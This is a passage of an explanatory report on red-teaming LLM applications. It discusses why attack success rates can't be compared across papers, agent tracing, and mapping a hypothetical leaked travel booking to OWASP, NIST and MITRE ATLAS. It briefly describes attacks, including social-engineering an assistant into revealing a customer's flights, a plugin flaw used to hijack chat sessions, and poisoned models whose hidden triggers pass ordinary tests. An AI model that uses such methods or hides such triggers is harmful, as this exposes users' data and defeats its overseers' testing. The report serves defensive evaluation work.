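The number of attempts matters even more. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The paper found a published comparison in which one method scored 89 per cent with 392 tries at each goal, while its rival scored 31 per cent with one try. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) graded the same replies in eight ways and found that, in one comparison, the choice of grading method changed which model looked more robust.

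Promptfoo accepts the criticism and estimates, in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, that such choices can move an attack success rate by 50 percentage points or more. It adds that its graders have been tuned on millions of replies, but gives no error rates for them. A company can reasonably follow its own rate over time if it keeps the attacks, the number of attempts and the grader the same, but it has much less reason to compare that rate with a competitor's.

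### Looking inside the agent

Most of these methods judge an application by what it writes, but an agent can do harm without mentioning it. Webster told Insight Partners in 2025 that, as applications turn into agents with sub-agents, "it's going to be hard to take that black-box approach". Black-box testing means sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing what happens in between. The travel assistant might pass a question to a second agent that fetches Lopez's booking but leaves it out of the reply as irrelevant. The reply would look harmless even though the access control had failed. A test can also report a leak that didn't happen, because a model can invent an itinerary for Lopez.

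Webster's answer is to add code that records what the application does at each step, and to feed those records, called traces, back to the testing software. A trace would show that the assistant had requested Lopez's booking while somebody else was logged in, regardless of what it wrote in its reply. An attacking model could also use the trace to see which tool it had come closest to exploiting. Part of this already exists, as Promptfoo's *Release Notes* list support for traces in two of its attack strategies, using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

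Traces cover only the steps that developers thought to record. They can also contain the data the test is meant to protect, which is another reason to use fictitious customers. But they don't require access to the language model's internals, which most developers lack. The travel company owns the code that fetches bookings, so it can record every request there. It can also make that code refuse any request for a booking that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer.

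## What does mapping findings to OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS add?

Suppose the travel company's tests expose Maria Lopez's booking and a person confirms the leak. The developers understand the finding, but the company's security manager, auditor and corporate customers would rather read about it in terms they already use. Promptfoo therefore labels its results with entries from published frameworks, including the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and MITRE ATLAS. The labels help people decide who should fix a fault and how to record it, but they add very little to the evidence that an application is safe.

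### A list, a process and a catalogue

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks kinds of risk, and OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. Prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure is second, and excessive agency is third. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs.

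Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP also collected 7,714 real incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave them a quarter of the weight. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams defend against it so heavily that few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. The travel company's problem has firmer support because the vote and the incident data agreed about sensitive information disclosure.

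The NIST framework is a process for managing risk. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates it to 26 January 2023, and NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, was still citing version 1.0 in November 2025. Following it is voluntary. It has four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks and what the rules are.
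- Map: work out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test for those risks and keep track of them.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with, and deal with them.

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It groups attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (the method). One case study describes how an attacker could use a 2023 flaw in ChatGPT's plugins and a malicious website to take control of a chat session and steal its history. The catalogue is still growing, and MITRE (2026) described new work in May on rehearsing such attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

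A company can use OWASP's list to say which kinds of failure it looked for, NIST's framework to explain how it manages risk, and ATLAS to show which attack methods it tried, but it can't use any of them to claim that its assistant is secure.

The frameworks also don't match exactly. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's list and found "substantial but uneven alignment". For example, OWASP's list omits attackers' preparations, while some of its risks rarely appear in the ATLAS cases. Companies can translate between the frameworks without buying software, because OWASP's free *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities to 25 frameworks, including NIST's and ATLAS.

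### Labelling the leaked booking

In Promptfoo, a developer can choose a framework entry instead of naming plugins one by one. Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the shorthand `owasp:llm:02` for sensitive information disclosure, and using it selects plugins that try to extract personal data. Promptfoo's report then groups the results under OWASP's headings.

Lopez's booking could carry these labels:

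| Framework | Entry | Why it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2026 edition | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | A stranger received a customer's personal data |
| OWASP, 2026 edition | LLM03, Excessive Agency | The assistant's account could read every booking |
| NIST, version 1.0 | Measure 2.7 and 2.10 | The company examined security and privacy risks and documented the result |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | An attacker manipulated the assistant with a crafted message |

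The choice between the two OWASP entries affects the repair. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, from the previous edition, includes almost the same case, in which a user receives another user's personal data, and attributes it to poor data sanitisation. A team following that entry might filter the assistant's replies. But if the assistant's account can read every booking, the fault is in the permissions, and the excessive agency label directs the team there. Web developers would recognise the same fault as broken access control, which ranks first on OWASP's older list for ordinary web applications.

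The company meets both NIST items by evaluating the risk and recording the results, so the leak itself doesn't breach either of them. Under Measure 2.10, a company that found the leak and documented it is in a better position than one that never looked.

Promptfoo's descriptions of these items need checking against NIST's text. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* puts its access-control tests under Measure 2.8 and describes that item as privacy and data protection, but NIST's 2.8 concerns transparency and accountability. Promptfoo also gives items 3.3 and 4.1 identical wording. An auditor who knows the framework would notice, so the travel company should copy the wording from NIST.

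Whether an ATLAS label applies depends on how the leak happened. It applies if somebody posed as Lopez's husband and talked the assistant into revealing her flights. If a customer asked an innocent question and received her itinerary by accident, there was no attacker and so no technique to record. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* includes AML.T0024 among its examples and describes it as extracting training data through queries. That technique fits this leak poorly because Lopez's booking came from a live database. The ATLAS entry for LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) is closer because it also covers data from sources connected to the model.

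Choosing tests by label can leave out the most relevant one. Promptfoo lists five plugins under `owasp:llm:02`, "sensitive information disclosure", but it lists the plugin that tries to reach someone else's records under OWASP's entry on weaknesses in document search and under NIST's 2.8. A travel company that ran only those five plugins might still catch a leak of someone else's records through one of the personal-data plugins, but it would skip the most direct attack. It should choose tests by asking what could go wrong with bookings, and add the labels afterwards.

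OWASP's numbers can also confuse readers because they change between editions. In September 2026, Promptfoo's documentation still used the 2025 numbering, in which LLM06 meant excessive agency. In the 2026 edition, LLM06 is unbounded consumption, such as an attacker running up a huge computing bill. Eight of the ten entries changed number. Sensitive information disclosure kept its number, so a report on Lopez's booking would still point to the right risk, but a report on excessive permissions could send a reader to the wrong one. Respan (2026), which sells a competing testing tool, sensibly recommends recording the edition with every finding.

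### Why Webster wants the labels

Webster has said little in public about the frameworks themselves. In their July 2025 post, Webster and D'Angelo wrote that in the United States, OWASP's list and NIST's framework "are often cited as key requirements". Promptfoo's list of authors describes Webster as an "Engineer & OWASP Gen AI Red Teaming Contributor", and his biography at SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives him the same role, but neither specifies what he contributed. The ATLAS mapping comes from unsigned documentation, so it is safer to credit it to Promptfoo than to Webster.

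OWASP's guide to red-teaming generative AI, published in January 2025, divides the work into four phases: the model, the safeguards and data sources around it, the system as a whole, and the system's behaviour when real people use it. The last three phases match Webster's insistence on testing the application as well as the model. Promptfoo has a ready-made set of tests for each phase.

Nobody is legally obliged to follow the two documents, so "requirements" is a strong word for them. Respan writes that auditors and large buyers still treat OWASP's material as a baseline. Respan and Promptfoo both profit if they do, but the claim is plausible. A travel company that wants a bank as a corporate customer may have to answer the bank's security questionnaire, which can cover OWASP's ten risks whether or not any law mentions them.

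The best argument for the labels is that they save explanation. Sauter writes in *OWASP Red Teaming*, a post on Promptfoo's blog, that OWASP's standing lets security leaders cite its risks and explain them to others. The people whose sign-off Webster waited for at Discord would probably have found a familiar heading easier to assess than a transcript of a chatbot misbehaving.

Labels can also get a finding to the right people. A company's security team already has a procedure for excessive permissions, with someone responsible for the repair and a deadline. A finding described as "the bot was tricked" may go to whoever writes the bot's instructions, who can't change what its account is allowed to read. A useful record for an auditor shows, with dates, that the company tested for a recognised risk, found Lopez's booking exposed, fixed the permissions and repeated the attack. The label makes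 that record easier to find, but the auditor should care about the test and the repair.

### What a clean report leaves out

Some entries describe risks that a conversation with the application can't reveal. Supply-chain risk includes a downloaded model that isn't what its publisher claims. Data and model poisoning includes a hidden trigger. The model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, so it would pass ordinary tests. Checking for either risk means inspecting model files, data sources and the build process. Promptfoo has a separate scanner for model files and acknowledges that it can't directly prevent poisoning. But its shorthand for the poisoning entry runs tests for harmful content, made-up facts and excessive trust in users' assumptions, all of which a poisoned model could pass.

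The mismatch is worse for NIST's items. Measure 3.3 is about giving users and others a way to report problems. Promptfoo maps it to tests for misinformation and excessive agency, which can't show whether the travel company has a complaints address. Promptfoo says on the same page that item 3.3 needs "organizational procedures". For Measure 2.11, which covers fairness, Promptfoo uses tests for harassment, hate and insults. An assistant could pass these tests and still offer some groups of customers worse fares. Anyone who reads the mapped results as a compliance score would be badly misled.

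Promptfoo handles one gap in ATLAS better by marking AI Model Access, one of the 16 tactics it lists, as having no direct checks. Respan recommends reporting all untested entries as untested and never counting them as passes. Promptfoo could reasonably mark resource development the same way. This is the ATLAS tactic in which attackers build or buy what they need beforehand. For that tactic, Promptfoo currently tests whether the application will help with crimes such as hacking or making weapons, but most of an attacker's preparation happens on computers the travel company will never see.

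Even when the tests fit the entry, a pass can be weak evidence. The five plugins for sensitive information disclosure generate only 25 tests by default, before strategies add variations. If each test had the same independent chance of exposing a booking, 25 clean results would establish only that this chance was below about 11 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An assistant that leaked on one attempt in ten would pass all 25 tests about 7 per cent of the time, and its report would then look the same as one for an assistant that never leaks.

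People still have to judge whether the tests were any good. Sauter quotes NIST's guidance on generative AI, which ties the quality of red-teaming to the red team's background and expertise. A framework label doesn't show either. OWASP's 2026 guide advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design systems that limit the damage when someone does fool it. For the travel company, the best evidence on excessive agency would be the account's permissions, which take a few minutes to check and don't depend on what the assistant says.

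### Does EU law punish too little testing?

Webster and D'Angelo also wrote that the EU AI Act "includes fines for insufficient testing and transparency". The fines exist, but the Act doesn't require most companies that build on somebody else's model to attack their own applications. Sauter writes more precisely that the Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models. The duty falls on their providers and has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

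Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to test them before sale and protect them against attack. The Act doesn't require red-teaming, though it would be a sensible way to do part of this work. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

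An assistant that looks up bookings and changes flights would normally fall outside both groups. The leak of Lopez's itinerary falls under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. The GDPR requires companies that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where the risk warrants it. Companies can choose how to test, but the requirement gives the travel company a much better legal reason to test its assistant than the AI Act does.
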